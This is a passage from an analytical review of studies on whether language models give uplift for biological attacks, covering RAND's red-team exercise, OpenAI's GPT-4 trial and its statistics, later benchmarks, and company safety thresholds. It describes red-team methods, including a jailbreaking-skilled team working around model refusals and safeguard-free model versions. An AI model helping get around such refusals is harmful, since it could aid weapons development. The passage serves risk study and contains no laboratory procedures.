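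RAND's result therefore applies to models that often refused requests, used by people who mostly were not experts at getting around refusals. Gopal and colleagues had already shown that developers could cheaply remove the safeguards from a downloadable model. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested such a model. They thought the unguarded models then available might be less capable, but they expected later ones to be more capable and less restricted.

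The three extra teams all worked on scenario 3. Two, which RAND called crimson cells, had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The one with model A scored 2.12, the third-lowest of all fifteen plans, and the one with model B scored 1.25, the lowest. These teams most resembled the novices the 2023 warnings were about. But RAND had no crimson cell with the internet alone, so nobody can tell whether the models helped these teams a little, did nothing or made their plans worse. Their scores show only that a model didn't bring them up to the level of the trained teams.

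RAND added the remaining team, the black cell, after seeing the others struggle with refusals. Its three members knew language models and jailbreaking very well but had no background in biology or operations. They used model B and scored 5.24, the highest score in the study. At first sight this is the most worrying result in the report, because it suggests that skill with chatbots can make up for a lack of biological knowledge.

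The black cell's result deserves less weight than that. The team started and finished late, so only four judges scored its plan, and the plan never went through the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.5 on average. Subtracting 0.5 gives 4.74, which is below the best score among the main teams. Mouton and colleagues also read the team's chat logs and talked to its members. They concluded that the team did well because it read the published research carefully, and that it relied on neither the model nor its jailbreaking skill for the central parts of the plan. This is an after-the-fact explanation for a single team, but it draws on the logs.

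If the explanation is right, the team's success counts against the idea that a model was what teams lacked, and it shows roughly how much the people mattered. With the same model and the same scenario, the black cell and the weaker crimson cell ended up four points apart, about eighteen times the average gap between teams with and without a model. Mouton and colleagues also wrote that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. If team membership matters that much, twelve teams were too few to isolate the effect of a chatbot unless that effect was very large.

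### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's study used more people than RAND's and gave them much less time. RAND's fifteen teams had a combined budget of up to 3,600 hours and produced fifteen scores. OpenAI recruited 100 individuals, gave them a single session of up to five hours, and scored each of them on five tasks. Fifty were biology experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience. The other fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course, although their median age was 25 and they were better educated than OpenAI had intended. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet, making four arms of 25.

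Gryphon Scientific wrote one task for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task was about a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. An expert from the firm graded the answers and another expert checked the grades, and neither could see who had used GPT-4. Control participants faced disqualification for using any generative AI, including the kind built into search engines.

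The two January studies came from separate institutions but were not fully independent. Gryphon supplied 18 participants and two of the eight judges for RAND's study, and Casagrande co-authored OpenAI's.

The main measure was accuracy, scored from 1 to 10 based on whether an answer included all the key steps. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students, though the length of the answers may account for some of that. OpenAI found no clear difference in how original the answers were, how long they took or how hard the tasks felt. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did as well as experts with only the internet.

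The experts gained more than the students, but the study can't show that a model helps experts more, because only the experts had the special version that answered dangerous questions. OpenAI withheld it from the students for safety reasons. In a rough text search of the chat logs, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or an error message, against about 1% of the experts'. The experts' version also differed in other ways, such as writing longer lists. The experts' larger gain could have come from knowing what to ask, from a model that rarely refused, or from both. Giving 25 more experts the ordinary version would have helped to separate these explanations.

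Some features of the design probably made GPT-4 look less useful than it was. It couldn't browse the web or run code. Using it was optional, and a few people in the GPT-4 arms never sent it a message, but their scores counted toward the average. OpenAI defended this as realistic, since a real attacker might also ignore a useful tool.

### The correction and the footnote

OpenAI reported that none of these gains was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, a standard way to limit false positives when running many tests. A single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real effect. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 40%. The correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of ten tests then has to meet a 0.5% threshold, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%.

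OpenAI compared the groups separately for each task, measure and cohort. With five tasks and two cohorts, that makes ten comparisons for accuracy alone and fifty across all five measures. OpenAI didn't state which number it divided by.

The correction made a small study much less sensitive. Suppose a study has 25 people in each arm and uses a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. The smallest effect it can detect with 80% power is roughly (1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/25), where 1.645 corresponds to a 5% threshold and 0.842 to 80% power. That gives 0.7 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. This is a large effect, since the average GPT-4 user would have to beat about three-quarters of the control group. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% changes 1.645 to 2.576 and raises the detectable effect to nearly 1.0, so the average GPT-4 user would have to beat about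 84% of the control group.

If GPT-4 had improved accuracy by half a standard deviation, an uncorrected test would have detected the improvement slightly more than half the time, and a test corrected for ten comparisons about one time in five. So the corrected tests would probably have come back negative even if GPT-4 had a moderate effect.

In a footnote, OpenAI added that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had no need to correct for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". It gave no p-value and didn't specify whether "this difference" refers to the experts or to all participants together. It almost certainly doesn't refer to the students alone, because for a gain of 0.25 to be significant with 25 people in each arm, their scores would need a standard deviation of only about half a point, which isn't plausible for an exercise like this.

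If the footnote refers to the experts, their gain was about half a standard deviation or more, and the phrase "at most a mild uplift" in OpenAI's summary is harder to defend. If the experts' result only just passed the 5% test, the 95% interval for their gain would run from about −0.2 to +1.9 points on a 10-point scale. (If it passed more comfortably, the interval would be narrower and entirely above zero.) "At most" implies an upper limit, which a statistically nonsignificant result doesn't establish.

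OpenAI's choice of the Bonferroni correction also fits poorly with its argument, in the same post, that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, because the correction makes false alarms less likely but real effects easier to miss. To its credit, the company was open about this weakness and published the data.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has reviewed scientific papers for three decades, wrote in his newsletter that the study should leave readers "more worried than comforted". His main complaint was the Bonferroni correction, which he argued is meant to guard against fishing expeditions, in which someone tests many unrelated ideas and reports the one that happens to work. OpenAI had one obvious question before it began, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. That question needs only one test, which by OpenAI's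 own account was significant. Marcus thought OpenAI had probably made the mistake innocently.

He is right about the main question. Each person's five accuracy scores measure much the same thing, and averaging them reduces noise, so a single test of the total is more natural and more sensitive than ten separate tests. The Bonferroni correction is also too strict when the tests are correlated, as these surely were. It would have been appropriate for a narrower claim, such as that GPT-4 helps with one specific stage.

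But the single test is weaker evidence than Marcus made it sound. OpenAI measured five outcomes in two groups and didn't say it had chosen total accuracy among experts as the deciding test beforehand. Picking that test after seeing the results is also a mild form of fishing for significance. The test was one-sided, which makes the 5% level easier to reach. Without the p-value, readers can't tell whether the result would remain significant after a modest adjustment, such as one for testing experts and students separately. Marcus quoted a friend's prediction that a more sophisticated analysis would show a "massively significant" effect, but neither of them had run it. He also complained that OpenAI hadn't named its statistical test, but the post's appendix names it.

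Marcus then pointed to how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, the level OpenAI had chosen as worrying. On each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it reached that level. If each task were a coin flip, this would happen by luck 1 time in 32, or about 3%. Marcus called the result significant "even by that crude measure".

The same fifty experts did all five tasks, so if chance put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 arm, that arm would tend to lead on every task. If the scores on different tasks were uncorrelated, the probability of the GPT-4 arm leading on all five by luck would be 1 in 32. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two tasks, it rises to 1 in 6. OpenAI's post doesn't give the real correlation, but it is very unlikely to be zero. The GPT-4 arm's lead on all five tasks is mild evidence that GPT-4 helped, and it overlaps heavily with the evidence from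 total accuracy, so the two shouldn't be treated as independent.

Marcus's most striking number came from one of those tasks, where four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with one of the 25 without it. He wrote that experts were therefore four times more likely to succeed with a model, and found it "shocking" that neither OpenAI nor the press had noticed. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five successes would still fall in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time, by a one-sided Fisher test. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a halving of the success rate to a thirtyfold increase. Marcus also picked this comparison from a table of ten, and the correction he objected to is meant to guard against that kind of selection.

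Some of his other points don't depend on the statistics. For instance, a threshold in a five-hour exercise may be unrelated to what a persistent group could do in a year. He asked for a larger study of experts with a single test announced in advance, which would have settled more than any reanalysis of the existing data.

Marcus also said that someone had to reconcile OpenAI's result with RAND's, but the two don't really conflict. RAND's interval extends to +0.80, or about 0.9 standard deviations of its teams' scores, so RAND couldn't have ruled out a gain as large as the one OpenAI's experts seem to have had. The tasks also differed in ways that favoured OpenAI's participants. They worked alone and answered specific questions in about three hours, and the experts among them had a model that answered without needing to be persuaded. RAND's teams had to produce a whole plan with models that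 often refused, and their seven weeks gave them plenty of time to find the same information elsewhere. Together, the studies suggest that an unguarded GPT-4 probably helped experts write somewhat better answers, but neither study could show whether that made anyone more dangerous.

### From the results to the headlines

Matthew Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both institutions may have overstated what they found. RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, but had tested only whether they improve written plans. OpenAI had described a mild uplift in "biological threat creation accuracy", but had tested only whether people could find information. RAND's overstatement might make people worry too little about an attack, while OpenAI's makes a gain in written answers sound like a gain in making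 weapons.

Walsh also objected that the scores discarded useful information. Two RAND plans could get the same low mark for different reasons, and knowing those reasons would help people who design defences. In OpenAI's grading, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the answer, so someone with one gap could score about as badly as someone who knew nothing. That rule suits a test of whether a whole procedure would work, but it is poor at detecting partial help, the most likely kind of help from GPT-4.

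Walsh wrote that OpenAI had used just one threat scenario, but its five tasks covered different processes and different agents. He also suggested that the same differences in score could have become significant with many more participants. In OpenAI's study that would have been evidence that GPT-4 helps, but in RAND's it would have been evidence that chatbots make attack plans worse.

RAND's claims grew stronger the further they were from the data. Near the end of the report, Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". In the key findings at the front, they wrote that planning a biological attack lay beyond the models' capability frontier, a stronger claim than an interval reaching up to +0.80 allows. RAND's circulated abstract held that the models "did not measurably change the risk". RAND's newsletter item *Does AI Increase the Operational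 Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) described existing models as "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". This wording dropped "measurably" and so left out the possibility that the study had missed something. In December 2025, RAND published Brent and McKelvey (2025), *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which argues the opposite about later models.

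DailyAI reported that RAND's final report had confirmed LeCun's assessment, but much of that assessment concerned laboratory work, which RAND hadn't tested.

OpenAI was more careful in its post than in its publicity. Silicon Republic reproduced a message telling the company's followers that "current models" were "at most, mildly useful for this kind of misuse", although OpenAI had tested one model, in two versions. Journalists then presented a finding about test scores as a finding about real-world risk. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* did so in its headline, and gave the impression that all participants given GPT-4 had the unrestricted version, when only the experts did. Business Insider's *ChatGPT probably won't help create biological weapons, OpenAI says* (2024) attributed to the company a prediction it hadn't made, and OpenAI's actual forecast,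 about future systems, was far less reassuring.

Other outlets kept more of the caveats. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator building ‘early warning system’ for AI biological weapon* reported that the finding was not conclusive. The Verge, in *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, noticed the footnote and reported that GPT-4 had given all participants a statistically significant advantage in total accuracy. That is a possible reading of an ambiguous sentence, and it gave the public the same finding that Marcus based his argument on.

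Some coverage treated the modest finding as suspicious. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* took a mocking tone. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, quoted Gizmodo's remark that the company wanted to ease concerns while under pressure from policymakers, and raised the possibility that OpenAI was playing down the danger. OpenAI had an interest in a mild result, and it chose the analysis that made the result look milder. But it also printed the footnote that undercut that analysis, called the need for more research "clear and urgent", and released its data for others to check. It would have had little reason to do any of that if it were trying to hide an alarming finding. More likely, it followed a routine statistical habit that did more harm than good on this question.

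## February 2024 to spring 2025: doubts about the risk persist while models pass experts on tests

In the year after RAND and OpenAI published their studies, the evidence favored people who doubted the biological risk, since hardly anyone else had published a detailed controlled comparison. Their doubts shaped academic reviews, a federal report on open models and a fight over a California law. Meanwhile the models kept getting better at biology, and by April 2025 the best of them scored about twice as high as virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Researchers ran only a few small trials with people in those months, so it was hard to tell how much that ability helped the people using the models.

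### Open models and a federal report

Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 23 colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* on 27 February 2024, a month after the RAND report. They asked how much marginal risk open models pose. They picked one study of each of seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and judged six of the analyses incomplete.

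For biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues used the Gopal paper as their example. They found that it described a threat but didn't establish how much risk existed without open models or how much open models would add. This restates, in terms of risk assessment, the objection that the study had no control group. They added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but that such studies don't by themselves show an increase in risk. But when they applied the same method to fake sexual images of real people, they found that open models had already added considerable risk and that defending against it looked hard.

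In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues cited the January studies as two findings that language models do not "significantly increase" access to the information an attacker would need. To a general reader, "significantly" sounds as if the studies had shown the effect to be small, which neither could. Kapoor and colleagues also suggested that information may not be a major barrier at all, and that governments might do better to intervene at later stages. They offered no reassurance about future models, and expected the marginal risk to change as models and defences improved.

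On 30 July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, published the report on open models that Biden's executive order had requested. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them. In the chapter on weapons and cyberattacks, *Public Safety*, the agency wrote, "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" over information on the internet.

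Neither January study supports a sentence that strong. The agency's only note on it names a possible exception, Google's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. NTIA's wording a few paragraphs earlier matches the evidence much better. There, citing RAND, the agency called it "unclear" how the information from open models compares with what people can find through a search engine.

The agency was more cautious about later models. It wrote that they might pose a risk if developers trained them on confidential or heavily curated weapons data, or if they became much better at reasoning in several steps. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) reported that the agency also admitted it could offer "relatively little insight" into future open models, and that even a perfect forecast of their abilities would leave the added risk very hard to quantify.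 OpenAI soon met the reasoning condition with o1-preview, a model released in September 2024 that works through a problem step by step before it answers.

Monitoring was a defensible recommendation on that evidence, but it has a weakness that both documents mention without emphasizing. Nobody can take back a model's weights after release, so a government that waits for evidence of harm from released models will get its warning too late to withdraw them. Monitoring protects people only if someone tests each model before release, with a test sensitive enough to detect a problem.

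### The fight over SB 1047

California's legislature was considering a bill that would have required such tests. Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to check whether these models could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and if so, take reasonable steps to prevent it.

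Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, opposed the bill in a letter of 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models, and cited Kapoor and colleagues. She contrasted these "hypothetical" dangers with demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. She also cited the NTIA report to argue that governments should leave open models alone for now.

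Wiener answered four days later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He cited a Bloomberg report that models were rapidly approaching a dangerous level of ability. One expert who had tested a model said such tools had gone from "absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". Wiener also quoted Kevin Esvelt, who expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic had identified the threat themselves.

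Neither politician cited the January studies directly. Lofgren relied on a paper that mentions them in a footnote and mainly found that researchers knew too little to measure the added risk. She treated that gap as a reason to call the danger hypothetical. Wiener's sources from AI companies were OpenAI's GPT-4 documentation from March 2023 and Amodei's testimony from July 2023. By August 2024 OpenAI had published its much milder finding about GPT-4, but Wiener didn't mention it. The January studies concerned models from 2023, while the bill was mostly about models that didn't exist yet, so citing them would have helped Lofgren a little without refuting Wiener.

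Lofgren's better argument was that developers had no standardised test to confirm that a model could cause critical harm. The January studies support her argument, since two well-resourced teams had spent months on tests that would probably have missed a moderate effect. Wiener replied that a legislature that waits for settled standards will never legislate, and that the largest developers had already promised such testing at the White House and at a summit in Seoul. Both arguments seem right. The bill would have made the promised testing a legal duty, with liability attached, before companies knew how to do it well.

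In another letter, also published by House Science Committee Democrats, members of Congress again told the speaker of the California Assembly that the bill lacked an evidentiary basis. They instead wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make such weapons. If laboratory work is what stops most attackers, as the sceptics argued, controls belong there. Such rules would also help if the sceptics were wrong.

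Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September. Lofgren welcomed the decision in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and asked for rules "based on empirical data". The veto cannot fairly be attributed to the null results, because opponents had also objected to the bill's likely effects on open models and on California's economy. A year later, an analysis for the California State Assembly quoted a warning from the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report warned that measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities advance suddenly.

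### The sceptics' fullest case

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the published research and concluded that the popular concerns had no support in the available scientific evidence, and that language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet alone.

Peppin and colleagues had four studies of chatbots to review: the MIT classroom exercise, which had no control group, the two January studies by OpenAI and RAND, and a trial by Anthropic. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" in its 2024 model card for Claude 3 without giving the sample size. Peppin and colleagues wrote that all three controlled studies found a non-significant increase in risk, but that is strictly true only of OpenAI's. RAND's teams did slightly worse on average with a model, and Peppin and colleagues' own table lists the statistical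 significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. They also noted that one consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, had worked on all three, so the studies could share blind spots.

The larger error is concluding "does not meaningfully increase the risk" from "no statistically significant uplift". The studies were too small to support that conclusion, and listing them together in a review doesn't add statistical power.

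Peppin and colleagues made a stronger case about the rest of the process. Finding information comes early, and an attacker must then obtain materials, do skilled laboratory work and release the result. No one had studied how better information affects those later stages. They cited an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. One of their two sources was Esvelt's 2022 Senate testimony, in which he warned about how easily such weapons might spread. The sceptics took the number as evidence of a high barrier, but Esvelt thought the group was already frighteningly large. The estimate doesn't show how many people a chatbot would add to that group.

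They also looked at specialised software that designs proteins or predicts the effects of genetic changes. They judged these tools still unreliable and in need of expert users, which confined the danger mainly to states and sophisticated groups. Even so, they advised researchers to focus on models built for biology rather than on all general-purpose chatbots. They thought language models without specialised biological data were unlikely to pose a risk, so long as the models couldn't take part in other stages of making a weapon.

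Some of the authors worked at Cohere and Mistral AI, which develop language models and could benefit from lighter regulation. Others worked at universities or at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. As with Open Philanthropy's funding in 2023, the company ties are a reason to check the argument, but they don't show that it is wrong.

Peppin and colleagues wrote that their review "does not offer conclusions for future models". They called it irresponsible to dismiss the possibility of harm, and described the danger as a future risk rather than an immediate one. Anyone who cited them as showing that the fear was baseless went beyond what they claimed.

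### Models overtake virologists on a test

In April 2025, researchers including a team at SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded, released the Virology Capabilities Test. Time's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that they had consulted virologists to write very difficult questions about what to do when a laboratory procedure goes wrong. Junior researchers take such problems to senior colleagues, so the test comes closer to measuring practical know-how than earlier exams about textbook facts.

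Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own declared areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the study, told Time that the results made him a "little nervous" because almost anyone could now consult a nonjudgmental AI virology expert.

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports that Claude went from scoring below the expert baseline on this test to comfortably above it within a year. On LAB-Bench, a set of research questions, the newest Claude beat human experts at planning a common kind of genetic work and came close to them at understanding protocols, but it was still worse at reading scientific figures.

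The test scored answers to questions, although Time's headline put the contest "in the lab", so the scores can't be read as success rates for laboratory work. If finishing a project meant solving five such problems in a row at the first attempt, the average virologist, at 22.1% each, would manage it about once in 1,900 tries. Virologists finish projects all the time because most steps are much easier than these questions, and because they can try again, look at the outcome and ask somebody. The test was meant to be extremely hard, so a model's lead on it is weak evidence about the ordinary steps where a beginner is most likely to fail.

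The person who wrote a test question has also already noticed what was wrong and described the relevant facts. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that the cells look odd, describe them to the chatbot, carry out the advice by hand and judge whether it worked. A wrong answer also has worse consequences there, and even o3 got more than half of the test questions wrong.

Still, the scores do count against one of the sceptics' claims, that chatbots only repeat what anybody can look up. If most specialists get a question in their own field wrong, the answer is probably not on the first page of search results. The advice to concentrate on specialised models had also begun to look doubtful, because the models that outscored the virologists were general-purpose ones. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern at RAND, reported in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the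 Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. They tested 11 models on biology questions and on writing instructions for common laboratory techniques, and the scores rose with the models' general reasoning ability, which suggests that a developer could make a model better at biology without intending to.

The RAND test also illustrates that a model can score highly without helping people much. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored highest, but when OpenAI gave GPT-4 to students and biologists in its own study, their answers improved only modestly. Persaud and colleagues used software to grade the written instructions and said that their marking scheme still needed work on matters such as the order of the steps, which is important in a laboratory procedure.

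### Small trials with people

Anthropic had meanwhile tried to measure the effect on people directly. In small controlled experiments, its employees and outside participants recruited through the company Sepal AI wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The versions of Claude that Anthropic gave the Sepal group included a special one that seldom refused harmful requests.

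The groups with Claude seemed to do better, and Anthropic reported "some amount of uplift to novices" from its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But even the highest-scoring plan by someone who had used a model contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in reality. Some biodefence experts who examined the model separately saw better knowledge of certain aspects of weaponisation, while others thought it made too many critical errors to carry out an attack from start to finish.

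The trial shows a problem with measuring uplift by scoring plans. A plan can become more accurate and complete while its chance of working stays close to zero. Gupta and colleagues' later framework helps by having reviewers judge the likelihood of completing the whole chain as well as accuracy and completeness. Company employees are also an odd stand-in for novices, because they probably know how to get good answers out of a chatbot, which would make the measured uplift larger than an ordinary beginner's.

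Anthropic's overall verdict in March 2025 was not far from the sceptics'. It wrote that existing models had not reached the point where it would consider the risk to national security substantially elevated, and that they could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps. Unlike the sceptics, though, it thought its models were getting closer to needing ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections in its policy, and it was investing in having them ready.

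That same month Esvelt, whose classroom exercise had started the public alarm in 2023, published a null result. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), he tested whether a model would help people foresee a danger that was not yet public. The danger was mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. A group of 43 scientists, all doubtful at first, had concluded that these microbes could be catastrophic and was about to publish a 299-page report. Esvelt ran his test before the report appeared, so nobody could look up the answer.

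Twelve people with graduate training in biology had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released such bacteria. Ten could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two could use only web search. Esvelt then asked two models the questions himself, trying not to give anything away. For comparison, he also graded a 2010 magazine article on a related idea. The grading scheme came from the report.

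| Source of the answer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten biologists with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web | 28.5 |
| Two biologists with the web only | 43.5 |
| Magazine article from 2010 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted by Esvelt | 80.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, prompted by Esvelt | 5 |

The difference between the two groups of biologists was not statistically significant, but a significant result was unlikely with only two people in the control group. A two-sided test based on the ranking of the scores would have shown a significant benefit from Claude only if both had scored below all ten people in the other group. The study also concerned experts trying to foresee a new threat, so it has little bearing on novices who want to reproduce a known one.

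Its most useful result is the gap between 28.5 and 80.2 with the same model. Claude gave the participants wrong information early on, and most of them built their answers on it. Esvelt kept asking for examples and a reappraisal, and got a much better answer. He acknowledged that knowing the right conclusion helped him avoid distractions, and that he might have unintentionally given the model hints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did the grading, which may have favoured a summary it had written itself. But Gopal and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023, when participants failed to get information that their model had. People who already know what they are looking for get far more from a model than people who don't, and a question test is closer to the first situation.

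Esvelt placed his results in a sequence of four stages. At stage one, a model cannot reason about the threat even when an informed expert asks the questions. At stage two it can do so only for such an expert, at stage three also for experts who don't know of the threat, and at stage four also for unskilled users. He put Haiku at stage one and Sonnet at stage two. A developer could use stage two as an early warning, but he cautioned that a model might skip a stage within a single generation, and one example can't show that the stages usually come in this order.

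Esvelt deserves credit for publishing a result that gave no support to fears about the models then on sale. But he still concluded that danger lay ahead, and it is hard to say what result from this design would have suggested otherwise. If the ten biologists with Claude had done well, he would have had evidence of a present danger, and when they did badly, he could treat the result as evidence that the danger was at an early stage.

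### Is tacit knowledge still a barrier?

The sceptics' case rested mostly on tacit knowledge. Peppin and colleagues quoted OpenAI's assessment of o1-preview and o1-mini, which found that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. But OpenAI called the risk limited, because making such a threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

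In the paper RAND published at the end of 2025, Brent and McKelvey argued that this reasoning gives false comfort. They said that people overrate tacit knowledge, and that a motivated person can put much of what such a project requires into words. Their main historical example was a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and they also cited past efforts to write down laboratory procedures in full. From these cases they listed the elements that make a technical project succeed and that a language model can describe.

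They then held long conversations with three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a laboratory task they considered a fair stand-in for more dangerous ones. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that these models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. In their view, the usual benchmarks missed this because they tested the wrong things. They recommended benchmarks based on the steps a project actually takes, but doubted that better tests alone would be enough.

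Part of this is persuasive. People often use "tacit" for both knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down and skill that only comes with practice. A chatbot can supply much of the unwritten knowledge, because a beginner can describe a problem and ask what usually causes it. The troubleshooting questions in the Virology Capabilities Test covered this kind of knowledge, and models did better on them than specialists. Sceptics who treat all tacit knowledge as out of a chatbot's reach are claiming too much.

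The evidence for the stronger conclusion is thin, however. The authors had no control group, and they asked the questions themselves, with enough expertise to judge the answers. One of their three models had misled Esvelt's biologists and then done well for Esvelt. Given his result, it isn't surprising that the model gave experts accurate guidance, and this doesn't show that a novice would get the same. No beginner tried to follow the instructions in a laboratory.

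The bomb-maker is a single success, and picking a success doesn't show how many people tried something comparable and gave up. Chemistry is also an imperfect guide to biology, because living material varies from day to day and can die for reasons that are hard to see.

The sceptics' historical evidence also has a gap, because the difficulty of making a new pathogen doesn't show that reproducing a known one is out of reach. Peppin and colleagues quoted veterans of the Soviet weapons programme on how complicated it is to produce a new strain of bacteria, but Brent and McKelvey were writing about reproducing something already known. A table that Peppin and colleagues adapted from the US National Academies rates the barrier as high for creating a new pathogen but only medium for some existing ones.

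RAND published the paper in a series for expert perspectives, while its January 2024 verdict came from a red-team study, a research report with a controlled design. The two also tested models about a year apart, so the paper does not amount to RAND reversing its verdict. Neither side of the argument could cite a trial in which novices did laboratory work with and without a chatbot, because the first results from such trials arrived only around the time RAND published the paper.

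### OpenAI's warning

OpenAI had already started to change its position. In February 2025 it released deep research, a tool that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February, the tool ran on an early version of o3, the model that outscored the virologists in April. The version of GPT-4 tested in the January 2024 study couldn't browse the web.

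OpenAI rated the tool's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as Medium, the highest rating at which its rules allowed a release. But it warned that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have moved them up to High. The warning was partly a forecast, and the company stood to lose if it proved right, since its rules barred the release of any model still rated High after safeguards. But calling a product nearly dangerous could also make it sound impressive, so OpenAI had reasons both to play down the risk and to play it up, and both probably influenced it.

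The warning is hard to reconcile with the reason OpenAI had given a few months earlier for calling the risk from o1-preview limited, which was that a model couldn't replace hands-on laboratory skill. That was still true in February 2025 and will remain true of any model that only writes text, so it could never have shown how close a model was to being useful to a novice. OpenAI now seemed to think that good written advice could get a novice further than the company had assumed, but nobody had yet published a laboratory trial that could check this.

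## May to August 2025: developers treat new models as possibly over the line

OpenAI's warning in February 2025 mattered because the company had already written down what it would do if the warning came true. Anthropic had made similar promises. On 22 May, Anthropic decided to treat Claude Opus 4 as if it had reached one of the company's capability thresholds, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent on 17 July. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

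### What the two policies required

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect on 14 May puts the line at "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A model over this line needs ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant to stop users from misusing the model and non-government attackers from stealing its weights. A higher line covers help to state weapons programmes.

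The equivalent in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the High level. A model reaches it if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, allowed. Like Anthropic's science graduate, OpenAI's novice has some training, defined as a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the next level, Critical, a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

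Neither policy defines "significantly" or "meaningful" numerically. Both companies use a fixed point of comparison, which for Anthropic is the tools available in 2023, so a model can be over the line without adding anything to what a rival already sells. OpenAI's framework partly allows for this. If a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase, that it announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the rival.

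The companies also reach their verdicts differently. OpenAI runs automated tests and chooses beforehand the score on each that would suggest a model may be over the line. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the results with any other evidence and can order deeper studies. It then makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders accept or reject. Anthropic tests a model fully when it is notably more capable than the last one it tested fully, which it defines as a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. It must then show that the model is unlikely to reach the line. If it can't, it has promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". OpenAI's framework has no such default, though the company promises to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross the line.

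### How Claude Opus 4 did on the tests

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety document released with the model, distinguished between rule-out and rule-in tests. If a model does badly on a rule-out test, Anthropic can conclude that it is below the threshold. A rule-in test is supposed to show that a model is above the threshold, which is much harder and usually requires human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

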